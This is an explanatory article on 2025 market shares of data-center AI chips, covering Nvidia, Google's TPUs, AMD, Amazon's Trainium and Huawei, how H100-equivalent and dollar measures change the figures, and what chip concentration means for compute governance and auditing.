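# Nvidia's and other vendors' shares of the data-center GPU market in 2025, and what concentration means for AI governance

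## Data-center AI chips, their makers and the terms of the debate

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip designed for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. Developers use accelerators to train models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers using a large body of text or images until its outputs improve, and then to run the trained models for users, which is called inference. Nvidia, a California company that started out in graphics chips, sold most of the accelerators that data centers bought in 2025, though the size of that majority depends on which chips one counts. Its position matters to AI governance because many proposals for overseeing AI developers rely on monitoring or controlling the chips they use.

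### Why AI needs parallel chips

Training or running a large model consists mostly of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online AI hardware guide *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as in effect a long series of these multiplications. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns produces a million entries. Each entry is the sum of a thousand products, so the calculation takes a billion multiplications. Each entry can be computed independently of the others, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on thousands of entries at once.

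The central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, suits long chains of steps in which each step depends on the last. Its designers devote many of its transistors to caches, which keep data close at hand, and to circuits that control the order of operations. Designers of a graphics processing unit (GPU) devote more of the transistors to arithmetic. According to Nvidia's guide to programming its GPUs, each thread of work runs more slowly than on a CPU, but thousands of threads run side by side and total throughput is much greater. Engineers first designed GPUs this way for images, where the same calculation applies to many pixels. Researchers then found that the design worked just as well for neural networks, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to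 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training. A data-center GPU is one that its maker sells for servers; in 2025 nearly all of them came from Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD.

A GPU remains programmable, so the same chip can simulate weather or train a chatbot. A custom chip gives up some of that range because one company has it designed for its own workloads. The industry calls this kind of chip an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) or sometimes an XPU. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the best-known example. *How to Think About TPUs*, in How To Scale Your Model, describes it as basically a core that specializes in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory.

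Lecture slides from Stanford CS149 (2025), a computing course, illustrate the trade-off between a chip's flexibility and its efficiency. They estimate that a GPU is about 10 times as efficient as an ordinary processor, a TPU about 20 times, and a chip with one fixed function 100 to 1,000 times. The fixed-function chip costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to design, and nobody can reprogram it afterwards. These are order-of-magnitude figures for teaching, and they probably overstate the TPU's lead over GPUs, since Nvidia now builds dedicated matrix units, called Tensor Cores, into its data-center GPUs.

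The categories of AI chip overlap. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, sorts accelerators into GPUs, ASICs and field-programmable gate arrays, which a buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. Jackson and Hogg caution that the line between GPU and ASIC is "often blurry", because the GPU began as an ASIC for graphics. They also describe an ASIC as a chip typically hard-wired to suit a specific AI algorithm. That description fits the TPU poorly, since Google trains and runs its own models on TPUs, and outside customers such as the developer Anthropic rent them for theirs. The classification affects market-share figures, because a figure for "accelerators" includes the TPU and a figure for "GPUs" does not.

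### From a design to a model developer

Blackwell GPUs made up most of Nvidia's accelerator sales by mid-2025. Nvidia's engineers design them using specialized software from firms such as Cadence and Synopsys. According to Jackson and Hogg, designing a chip of this class takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia is "fabless", meaning it has no chip factories of its own, and its *2026 Annual Review* (2026) lists the suppliers that do the manufacturing.

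Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, prints Nvidia's circuits onto silicon wafers. It uses lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, the only supplier of machines precise enough for the latest generations of chips. A Blackwell GPU contains two of the resulting pieces of silicon, called dies. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit right beside the dies and supply data fast enough to keep them from being idle much of the time. Nvidia buys this memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. These stages of supply are about as concentrated as chip design. TSMC then joins the dies and memory into one unit with a packaging process called CoWoS.

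The research institute Epoch AI estimates that a B200, a common Blackwell model, costs around $6,400 to produce. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

Few of these GPUs are used alone. The most popular configuration by far is the NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that holds 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs. Analysts estimate its price at $2.6 million to $3.5 million. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble products for Nvidia, but customers appear to buy most Nvidia-based servers from other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, or to assemble their own. Nvidia's direct customer is therefore often a server maker or a distributor. Nvidia books the sale when it delivers to that customer, which can be weeks or months before the chip is used in a data center.

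After that wait, the chip usually goes to a hyperscaler, one of the largest data-center operators. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes most of the world's AI computing power to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and sometimes includes Oracle in that group. Smaller AI-focused clouds, such as CoreWeave, own a good part of the rest. The best-known model developers mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI gets it primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google; neither owns more than a small part of what it uses. Developers inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind, presumably work mostly on their parents' chips. For an independent developer, the firm that designs the chip, the firm that owns it and the firm that trains a model on it are commonly different.

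### Merchant vendors and captive chips

Nvidia and AMD are merchant vendors, which sell accelerators to any buyer within the limits of export law. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are captive chips, meaning that the company that designs them also owns them and either is their main user or rents them out.

A captive chip can still have outside makers. Google sets the TPU's overall architecture, while Broadcom, an American chip designer, does the physical design, places the manufacturing orders with TSMC and sells the finished TPUs to Google. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs and keeps more of the work in-house, with some help from the design firms Marvell and Alchip. TSMC also makes Trainium. Because TSMC is Nvidia's main manufacturer too, a company that builds its own accelerator to avoid relying on Nvidia may still rely on the same manufacturer.

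Captive chips compete with merchant ones when cloud companies rent them out. Anthropic cannot buy Trainium chips from Amazon, but it can rent hundreds of thousands of them, and work that runs on Trainium needs no Nvidia GPU. Nvidia therefore names Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft as competitors in the same document that lists their cloud businesses as customers. It names Huawei in four of its five categories of competitor, including suppliers of AI chips and cloud companies with in-house designs. In 2025 Google was the only direct buyer of its TPUs, but Epoch AI expected it to sell them to outside customers, including Anthropic, in 2026. Such sales would make Google more like a merchant vendor.

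### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chip counts and dollar totals are both misleading units for comparing vendors. Counting chips treats a small old accelerator and a large new one as equals. Counting dollars mixes computing power with profit margins, which is a serious problem when one company sells at a high markup and another supplies itself. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, while an Nvidia H100 has sold for over $20,000. According to the chips' specifications, the Trainium2 performs about two-thirds as many operations per second as the H100. One H100 is therefore equivalent to five or more Trainium2 chips in dollars, but only about one and a half in computing power.

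The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures arithmetic. To compute it, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divides by the same figure for the H100, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI understands 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format, to be widely used for inference and, at the major laboratories, for training. For chips that cannot handle 8-bit numbers, it uses 16-bit performance instead. It chose the H100 as the unit of comparison because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative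 computing power of all accelerators from five large designers at more than 15 million H100e.

H100e is based on a chip's specifications, and delivered performance can differ from them a good deal. *All About Rooflines* lists three limits on how fast an algorithm runs: the speed of arithmetic, the bandwidth for moving data, and the amount of memory. H100e reflects only the first. Nvidia's H200, for example, is an updated H100 that differs mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The two chips have about the same H100e value, even though a model too large for one H100's memory may fit on one H200. Software and networking can also keep chips well below their peak performance. Epoch AI acknowledges that the proxy is imperfect but defends operations per second as the most useful single figure. That seems fair for comparing whole vendors, but much less so for choosing between two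 chips.

The inputs are uncertain too. Chip companies seldom disclose unit sales, and in most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals the upper bound is roughly twice the lower. A vendor's share in H100e is calculated from these estimates, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

### Compute governance and external audit

Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting access to computing power ("compute"). Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a better means of governing AI than data or algorithms, which people can easily copy and share. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips because they are physical goods, computing power is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain. The American licensing rules of August 2022, which restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100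 to China, are an early example of compute governance. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some dangerous models may need little compute, and that careless controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

A vendor's market share bears on the last of those four properties. Suppose a government wants a register of every large accelerator in the world. If one vendor sold nearly all of them, the government could start with that vendor's order book, although many entries would name a server maker instead of a data center's address. If captive chips supplied a third of the world's computing power, the order book would omit them, and the government would also need internal records from Google and Amazon. Similarly, the reach of any rule that chip designers must build into their hardware depends on how much of the computing power in use comes from designers bound by that rule.

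In an external audit, a party independent of the developer checks the developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes external safety and security audits for the most capable systems, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", including how a company allocates its compute. It calls for auditors who are free of commercial and political influence. The proposal has four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. The top two levels are technically and organizationally out of reach for now, according to the paper.

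Hardware matters to auditors because some of a developer's claims are about how it has used its chips, such as a claim that it has trained no model above a certain size. An auditor who cannot rely on the developer's own logs needs other evidence, perhaps from the records of the cloud company that owns the chips, or from attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity and software state. With one dominant vendor, the auditor has only one family of hardware to understand, but must trust a single company that makes its money from the developers' expansion. If a developer spreads its work over Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, the auditor must learn three systems, and perhaps no single chip designer can account for all the work.

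## Nvidia's share in 2025 under different definitions of the market

Published figures for Nvidia's share of the market in 2025 range from about 65% to 95%. They differ mainly because their publishers made different choices about which chips to include, whether to count dollars, chips or computing power, and whether to count one period's sales or every chip sold to date.

The highest figure for Nvidia's share is 95% of the GPU market in the first quarter of 2025, with AMD holding the other 5%. It comes from a press release by the research firm Futurum, *Data Center Semiconductor Market Is Set to Exceed $500 Billion in 2029* (2025). Futurum treats custom chips, such as Google's TPUs, as a separate market, so their sales don't affect Nvidia's share. The release gives no unit for these percentages, but they are probably shares of revenue, since it sizes the rest of the market in dollars.

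TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market in 2025 lower, at about 70%. TrendForce, a firm that follows the chip industry, published this figure on 30 October, so it is partly a forecast. The market it covers evidently includes custom chips, because TrendForce expects their growth to reduce Nvidia's share in 2026. Again, the source doesn't state the unit used to measure share.

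Voronoi, a data-graphics site, measures market share by computing power and puts Nvidia at 65.5% of the H100 equivalents (H100e) that five chip designers shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025. Epoch AI puts Nvidia at "over 60%" of the total computing power sold to date.

| Nvidia's share | Chips counted | Unit | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Data-center GPUs | Probably revenue | First quarter of 2025 | Futurum |
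| About 70% | AI chips, including custom chips | Not stated | 2025, partly forecast | TrendForce |
| 65.5% | Accelerators from five designers | H100e shipped | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Voronoi |
| Over 60% | Accelerators from the same five | H100e, total stock | As of January 2026 | Epoch AI |

### Which chips count

The fourth quarter of 2025 shows how much the choice of chips matters when the unit stays the same. According to Voronoi, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. The total is about 4.5 million. Nvidia's share of it depends on which of the other four one leaves in:

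| Chips counted | Total H100e | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | 3.19 million | 93% |
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei | 3.32 million | 89% |
| All except Huawei | 4.38 million | 68% |
| All five | 4.52 million | 66% |

Google accounts for most of the drop. Adding Huawei as a third merchant vendor lowers Nvidia's share by four points, and adding Google's and Amazon's captive chips lowers it by more than twenty. For a company that wants to buy accelerators outright and cannot buy from Huawei, Nvidia's share is close to 93%. A government that wants to know how much of the world's new computing power a rule on Nvidia's chips would cover should use the 66% figure.

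Besides these five, Meta and Microsoft have custom chips, Intel sells an accelerator called Gaudi, and several startups and smaller Chinese companies design chips. Epoch AI thinks that chips from the designers it does not track provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. If those designers supplied 10% of the quarter's shipments, Nvidia's share would be 59% instead of 66%.

The fourth-quarter figures appear to be Epoch AI's. Voronoi defines H100e exactly as Epoch AI does, and the numbers fit the dataset that Epoch AI released on 8 January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). In that dataset, Huawei's two rows for the quarter add up to 132,000. Nvidia's rows for the quarter stop at 26 October and add up to 722,000. Nvidia's quarterly compute revenue grew 19%, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia Q4 shines, sees strong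 hyperscaler, enterprise demand*. If Nvidia shipped 19% faster from 26 October until the end of December, the full quarter would come to 2.9 million H100e, within about 2% of Voronoi's figure.

Amazon's number is the exception. The January dataset had 388,000 H100e for the quarter, but Epoch AI later sharply cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales after Amazon disclosed a total. Voronoi's figure of 221,000 is consistent with the lower estimate.

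The result for the full year is nearly the same. Adding the fourth quarter to Epoch AI's figures for the first three, and using the lower Trainium2 estimate, gives about 13.7 million H100e for 2025. Nvidia sold 8.9 million of them, or 65%. Counting only Nvidia and AMD, Nvidia's share was again 93%.

### How Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips

Without regular unit figures from Nvidia, Epoch AI works backwards from the company's quarterly revenue. The calculation for each GPU model in each quarter is roughly:

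GPUs sold = compute revenue × share from hardware × share from that model ÷ average price

Nvidia's data-center revenue has two parts, compute and networking (the cables and switches that connect chips). Epoch AI excludes networking. From February to October 2025, compute made up $111.0 billion of Nvidia's $131.4 billion in data-center revenue. A little of the compute revenue came from software and from renting out computing power, so Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of it came from hardware.

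Estimates of how Nvidia's sales divide between models come mostly from what its executives tell investors. They put Blackwell's revenue at $11 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025, about a third of data-center revenue, and at nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter. By the quarter that ended in October, the newer B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales. Most of the remaining compute revenue in 2025 came from the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, the H200 and the H20, a much weaker version that Nvidia designed for China. The H20 brought in $4.6 billion in spring 2025, around the time the US government stopped its export.

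Prices are the least reliable input, because Nvidia does not publish them and large customers negotiate discounts. Epoch AI sets a price range for each GPU model from press reports and analysts' estimates. For 2025 it uses $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200, with an average of about $25,600, and $10,000 to $13,000 for an H20.

Blackwell GPUs are harder to price because most customers buy them as part of an NVL72 rack. Dividing the estimated price of a rack by its 72 GPUs gives $36,000 to $49,000 each, but some of that money is networking revenue and some goes to other companies that supply parts of the rack. Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200, a range it describes as "somewhat unprincipled", and $38,000 to $49,000 for a B300.

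The quarter that ended in January 2025 is easy to check by hand. Dividing $11 billion of Blackwell revenue by $37,000 per GPU gives about 297,000 GPUs. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, and Epoch AI spreads each quarter's sales evenly across its days. About 70% of this quarter fell in 2024, so about 210,000 of the GPUs belong to the last calendar quarter of that year. Epoch AI's dataset lists 201,000, and the deduction for software and services explains part of the difference.

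#### The check against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Jensen Huang gave a rare direct count, saying that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China up to October. He counted each of the two dies in a Blackwell package as a GPU, so the Blackwell figure is 3 million under the usual count of one GPU per package.

Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. The total of 6.8 million is very close to Huang's 7 million for a method that doesn't use unit counts. The split between generations is less accurate, with Blackwell about 15% too low. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because 2.54 million GPUs contain about 5.1 million dies, and the chief executive of a listed company would be unlikely to round that up to 6 million.

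Epoch AI offers several explanations and does not choose between them. It may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or overestimated Blackwell prices. Customers may also have bought more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than it assumes.

Estimates of Hopper revenue show a similar gap. Huang put Hopper sales outside China at $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU, while Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue gives about $126 billion. Some of the excess could be server parts, or lesser GPUs that Epoch AI does not count separately. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that the split counts some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue, which would explain both the high Hopper figure and the low Blackwell one, but Nvidia's statements about the split were fairly specific.

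The mismatch has little effect on Nvidia's market share. If Huang's count is right and the missing 460,000 Blackwell GPUs were all B200s or B300s sold in 2025, they would add about 1.2 million H100e to Nvidia's total for the year and raise its share from 65% to 68%. Any overcount of Hopper GPUs in 2025 would offset part of that increase.

#### Error bands

Epoch AI is more confident in its Nvidia estimates than in those for any other vendor. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimates 541,000 units of Nvidia's B300, with a 90% interval of 461,000 to 638,000. For Google's TPUv7, it estimates 51,000 units, with a proportionally wider interval of 24,000 to 78,000. Much of the uncertainty about Nvidia's share therefore comes from the estimates for its rivals.

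Epoch AI publishes no interval for Nvidia's share itself, but its intervals for individual chips give a rough one. In the third quarter, Nvidia's share of the five designers' H100e is 56% if every Nvidia model is at the bottom of its interval and every TPU is at the top, and 71% if the reverse is true. Both extremes are unlikely because every Nvidia estimate would have to be wrong in one direction and every TPU estimate in the other, so the true share is probably well inside that range.

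### Chips, computing power and dollars

The third quarter of 2025 is the last that Epoch AI's January dataset covers in full, with units, H100e and estimated purchase cost for each vendor. The percentages in this table are shares of the five vendors' total. Amazon's row uses the lower Trainium2 estimate.

| Vendor | Chips | H100e | Purchase cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032,000 (42%) | 2,373,000 (64%) | $39.5 billion (79%) |
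| Google | 781,000 (32%) | 796,000 (21%) | $3.6 billion (7%) |
| Amazon | 325,000 (13%) | 219,000 (6%) | $1.3 billion (3%) |
| Huawei | 200,000 (8%) | 132,000 (4%) | $3.8 billion (7%) |
| AMD | 114,000 (5%) | 203,000 (5%) | $2.1 billion (4%) |

Nvidia accounted for well under half of the chips sold, almost two-thirds of the computing power, and nearly four-fifths of the spending. Its share by chip count is low because its chips are more powerful. A B300 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, while the TPUv6e, which made up most of Google's purchases that quarter, has that of 0.93.

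The unit hardly matters if the market includes only GPUs. Nvidia's share of the combined Nvidia and AMD total is 90% in chips, 92% in H100e and 95% in dollars. The dollar share agrees with Futurum's figure for the first quarter, which is some further reason to think that Futurum was measuring revenue. The unit becomes important when the market also includes custom chips, because they are smaller and much cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs.

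It is less clear what TrendForce's 70% measures. The figure lies between Nvidia's share of computing power and its share of spending. TrendForce refers to shipments when it compares GPUs with custom chips, which suggests a count of units, but Epoch AI's unit share for Nvidia is far below 70%. If TrendForce did count units, the two must disagree about how many custom chips there were or which ones to count.

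#### Price per H100e

Dividing a chip's price by its H100e value gives the price of a standard amount of computing power. The prices here are Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, or close to them:

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $11,400 | 0.15 | $76,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,600 | 1 | $25,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,000 |
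| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $15,000 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.5 | $11,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPUv7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Google TPUv6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

Google paid about $5,200 per H100e for its newest TPU, the TPUv7, roughly a fifth of what a buyer paid for an H100. The B300 is a slightly fairer comparison, because few customers were still buying H100s by late 2025. The TPUv7 costs a bit less than a third as much per H100e as the B300. A dollar spent on Nvidia's chips in 2025 therefore bought much less computing power than a dollar Google spent on TPUs, so Nvidia's share is larger when measured in dollars than in computing power.

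The H20 is an extreme case, with buyers paying about three times as much per H100e as buyers of the H100. Export rules left Chinese companies few alternatives, and H100e doesn't count the H20's memory. High prices per H100e also explain why Huawei took in slightly more money than Google in the third quarter with a sixth of the computing power.

Most of the gap between Nvidia and Google seems to be markup. Epoch AI estimates that a TPUv7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to produce and a B200 costs $6,400. Production costs per H100e are nearly the same, at around $2,200 for the TPUv7 and $2,500 for the B200. Nvidia earns nearly six times the production cost on each B200, while Google pays Broadcom somewhat more than twice the production cost of a TPUv7.

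This contrast is overstated for two reasons. Nvidia's revenue per B200 includes some server parts, such as the CPU, and its price also covers the cost of designing the chip, whereas Google pays its own TPU architects separately from what it pays Broadcom. Nvidia's markup is still large. An economist studying market power would want a share that includes the markup, but including it distorts an estimate of how far a rule about chips would reach.

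### Nvidia's revenue for the full year

Nvidia's fiscal year 2026 ran from late January 2025 to 25 January 2026, so it nearly matches calendar year 2025. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports total revenue of $215.9 billion for the year, including $193.7 billion from data centers, which was 68% more than the year before. Data-center revenue rose from $51.2 billion in the quarter to 26 October (Nvidia, 2025) to $62.3 billion in the next quarter, according to Nvidia's following release.

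The $193.7 billion includes networking revenue, so it isn't comparable to other companies' chip sales. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's compute revenue at $111.0 billion for the first three quarters. For the fourth quarter, Constellation Research quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as reporting $51.3 billion from compute and $11.0 billion from networking. Compute revenue for the year was therefore $162.3 billion.

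AMD does not report its accelerator revenue separately. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for that revenue total about $4.6 billion for the first three quarters of 2025. Valuing AMD's fourth-quarter H100e at the third quarter's average price would add about $2.3 billion. That would put AMD's total for the year at roughly $7 billion and Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined accelerator revenue at 96%.

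Google earned no revenue from selling TPUs in 2025, but its spending on them can stand in for revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in a year that ended in early November. Nvidia's share by dollar value is 90% when TPUs are included on this basis. Its share of the same three companies' chips for 2025 is 72% when measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). The 18-point gap comes entirely from price differences.

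The result also depends on the price assigned to captive chips. Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs is around 60%, compared with about 75% for Nvidia as a whole. At a 75% margin, Google would have paid 1.6 times as much for the same TPUs, or about $19 billion, and Nvidia's share would be 86%. This calculation may become less hypothetical as Google sells TPUs to outside customers, and Epoch AI plans to adjust its cost figures to the average price that all TPU buyers pay.

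Adding Trainium2 and Huawei's Ascend chips, at the prices in Epoch AI's dataset, brings the total to about $200 billion and Nvidia's share to 81%. This can be partly checked against a forecast by the research firm Omdia, which gives no vendor shares but expected $207 billion in sales of GPUs and other AI accelerators in 2025. Nvidia's $162.3 billion would be 78% of that. The two shares may be close partly by chance, because Omdia also includes reconfigurable chips and some CPUs, and it made the forecast before the year was over. Dividing Nvidia's whole data-center revenue by Omdia's total would give 94%, which is similar to Futurum's figure but wrong, because Nvidia's revenue includes networking and Omdia's total does not.

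Nvidia's data-center revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of that data-center revenue, or 56%. This growth doesn't show that Nvidia's share rose, because spending on custom chips was also growing, and the companies that design those chips are among these hyperscalers.

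### A year's sales and the whole stock

A rule requiring a new feature in every accelerator applies to chips not yet sold, so its reach depends on vendors' shares of sales, while the reach of an inventory of existing chips depends on their shares of the stock. Nvidia's two shares were almost the same in 2025, at 65% of the year's sales and 67% of the year-end stock, or about 13.6 million of about 20 million H100e. The stock estimate adds all of Epoch AI's rows since 2022 to the fourth-quarter figures.

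Nvidia's share of 2025 sales is close to its share of the total stock because vendors sold about two-thirds of the stock's computing power in 2025 alone. The true gap may be even smaller, since the dataset has no figures for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before 2024, which slightly inflates Nvidia's share of the stock. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips. Most of these would presumably be old Nvidia GPUs, each of which counts as only a fraction of an H100.

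The recorded stock also includes delivered chips that are not yet running. When sales grow this quickly, a fair part of the stock may still lack a building or power.

### Figures for other markets and other years

Some of the percentages that people quote for Nvidia's AI business are its shares of the market for PC graphics cards, which people buy largely for games. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks graphics hardware, put Nvidia's share of that market at 94% in the second quarter of 2025 and 92% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware's *Latest GPU market analysis shows Nvidia losing ground to AMD*. In the third quarter, the market totaled 12.0 million cards, with AMD at 7% and Intel at 1%. Nvidia sold about one million data-center GPUs in the same period. The two markets are easy to confuse because Nvidia's share of data-center GPUs that quarter, measured in H100e, was also 92%.

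According to secondary accounts, the research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia had 98% of the data-center GPU market by units in 2023. That figure was out of date well before 2025, because AMD launched the MI300X, its competitor to the H100, only in December 2023 and had more than $5 billion in accelerator revenue in 2024.

Even for 2023, it holds only if the market is defined to exclude custom chips. Epoch AI's dataset has about 1.3 million Nvidia data-center GPUs and about 1.0 million Google TPUs for that year, which gives Nvidia 56% of the two companies' total.

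## The other vendors and where their shares are heading

Google's TPUs supplied more new computing power in 2025 than the chips of Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Beijing chip designer Cambricon combined. None of the five companies publishes how many data-center AI chips it sold that year, although Cambricon comes close. Epoch AI therefore estimates each vendor's volume from different evidence, and the estimates vary widely in quality.

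| Vendor | Estimate for 2025 | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $12 billion of TPUs | 2.8 million | Broadcom's revenue |
| Amazon | About 1.1 million Trainium2 chips | 0.7 million | Amazon's cumulative total |
| AMD | About $7 billion of Instinct GPUs | 0.7 million | AMD's data-center revenue |
| Huawei | About 800,000 Ascend chips | 0.5 million | Outside analysts |
| Cambricon | About 110,000 Siyuan 590 chips | 0.03 million | Cambricon's annual report |

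### AMD

AMD sells its data-center GPUs under the name Instinct and reports their revenue together with that of its EPYC server CPUs. It disclosed that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that quarterly revenue from its MI300 chips passed $1 billion that spring. Epoch AI had less information for 2025, so it assumed a range for Instinct's share of data-center revenue in each quarter.

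| Quarter of 2025 | Data-center revenue | Assumed Instinct share | Instinct revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Second | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion |
| Third | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.4 billion |

The three ranges add up to $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Epoch AI gives a slightly lower range for the third quarter elsewhere in the same documentation, which suggests how approximate the split is.

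AMD had a poor first half of 2025. US export rules introduced in April stopped it from selling the MI308, a chip made for China, and the company took an $800 million charge. Demand for its new MI325X was also weak, partly because the chip reached the market at about the same time as Nvidia's B200. Sales recovered in the third quarter with the MI350 series.

Converting revenue into chip counts adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that an MI325X costs between $10,000 and $20,000, because large customers seem to have received steep discounts. If every GPU AMD sold in the second quarter was priced in that range, revenue of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion could represent 40,000 to 130,000 chips.

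AMD's data-center revenue overstates its GPU revenue because it includes CPUs. TechInsights' *AMD Continues Advancement in the AI Datacenter Chip Market* (2025) compares AMD's $3.7 billion for the first quarter with Nvidia's $39.1 billion, which makes AMD look about a tenth of Nvidia's size. But more than half of the $3.7 billion probably came from CPUs. AMD's Instinct GPUs alone were 3% to 4% of the two companies' combined total, a little below the 5% that Futurum gives for the same quarter. TechInsights nevertheless expected AMD to reach 13% of the market for AI data-center chips by 2030.

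### Google's TPUs in Broadcom's accounts

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, reported almost exactly $20 billion in AI chip revenue for its fiscal year 2025, which ended on 2 November. That figure includes networking chips. Broadcom's executives said its custom accelerators, called XPUs, made up about 65% of it, or $13 billion.

Broadcom doesn't disclose how much of the $13 billion came from Google, but a disclosure by Meta allows an estimate for 2024. Because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed that it had spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year. Google and Meta were Broadcom's two main XPU customers in 2024, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

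Epoch AI estimates in several ways that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. Google's capital spending grew by roughly 75%, and the same growth in TPU spending would give $12 billion to $13 billion. Estimates that Google accounts for 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue also give about $12 billion, and other analysts' models give $11 billion to $13 billion. The analysts presumably start from the same Broadcom statements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate measurements would be. Still, the total is unlikely to be far off, since Google can't have spent more on TPUs than Broadcom earned. Google's TPU spending grew by about two-thirds from 2024, close to the 68% growth in Nvidia's data-center revenue.

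The number of TPUs is less certain than the spending. Epoch AI adds up what the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts of each TPU cost, and then assumes a gross margin for Broadcom:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Its central estimate of the margin is 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. The bank UBS estimated 55%, while Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50% on an earnings call in 2026. If a TPUv7 costs $5,000 to produce, a 50% margin implies a price of $10,000 and a 65% margin implies about $14,300. Since the calculation starts from Google's total spending, the lower price would imply 43% more chips than the higher one.

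The estimate also depends on the mix of TPU models, for which Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts. Nvidia and AMD phase in a new generation over several quarters, but TPU production apparently switches quickly from one to the next. Epoch AI understands that Google mostly bought the v6e and the larger v5p in 2025, and that the v7 entered production in the second half. At the third quarter's average price of about $4,600 per chip, $12 billion would buy about 2.6 million TPUs.

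### Amazon's corrected count

In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On 5 February, Amazon told investors that it had "landed" 1.4 million. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure, so its first estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8.

Most of the evidence behind that estimate concerned Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon runs for Anthropic. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimates that two Rainier sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1.03 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Getting from there to a total for Amazon takes two more numbers:

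total Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

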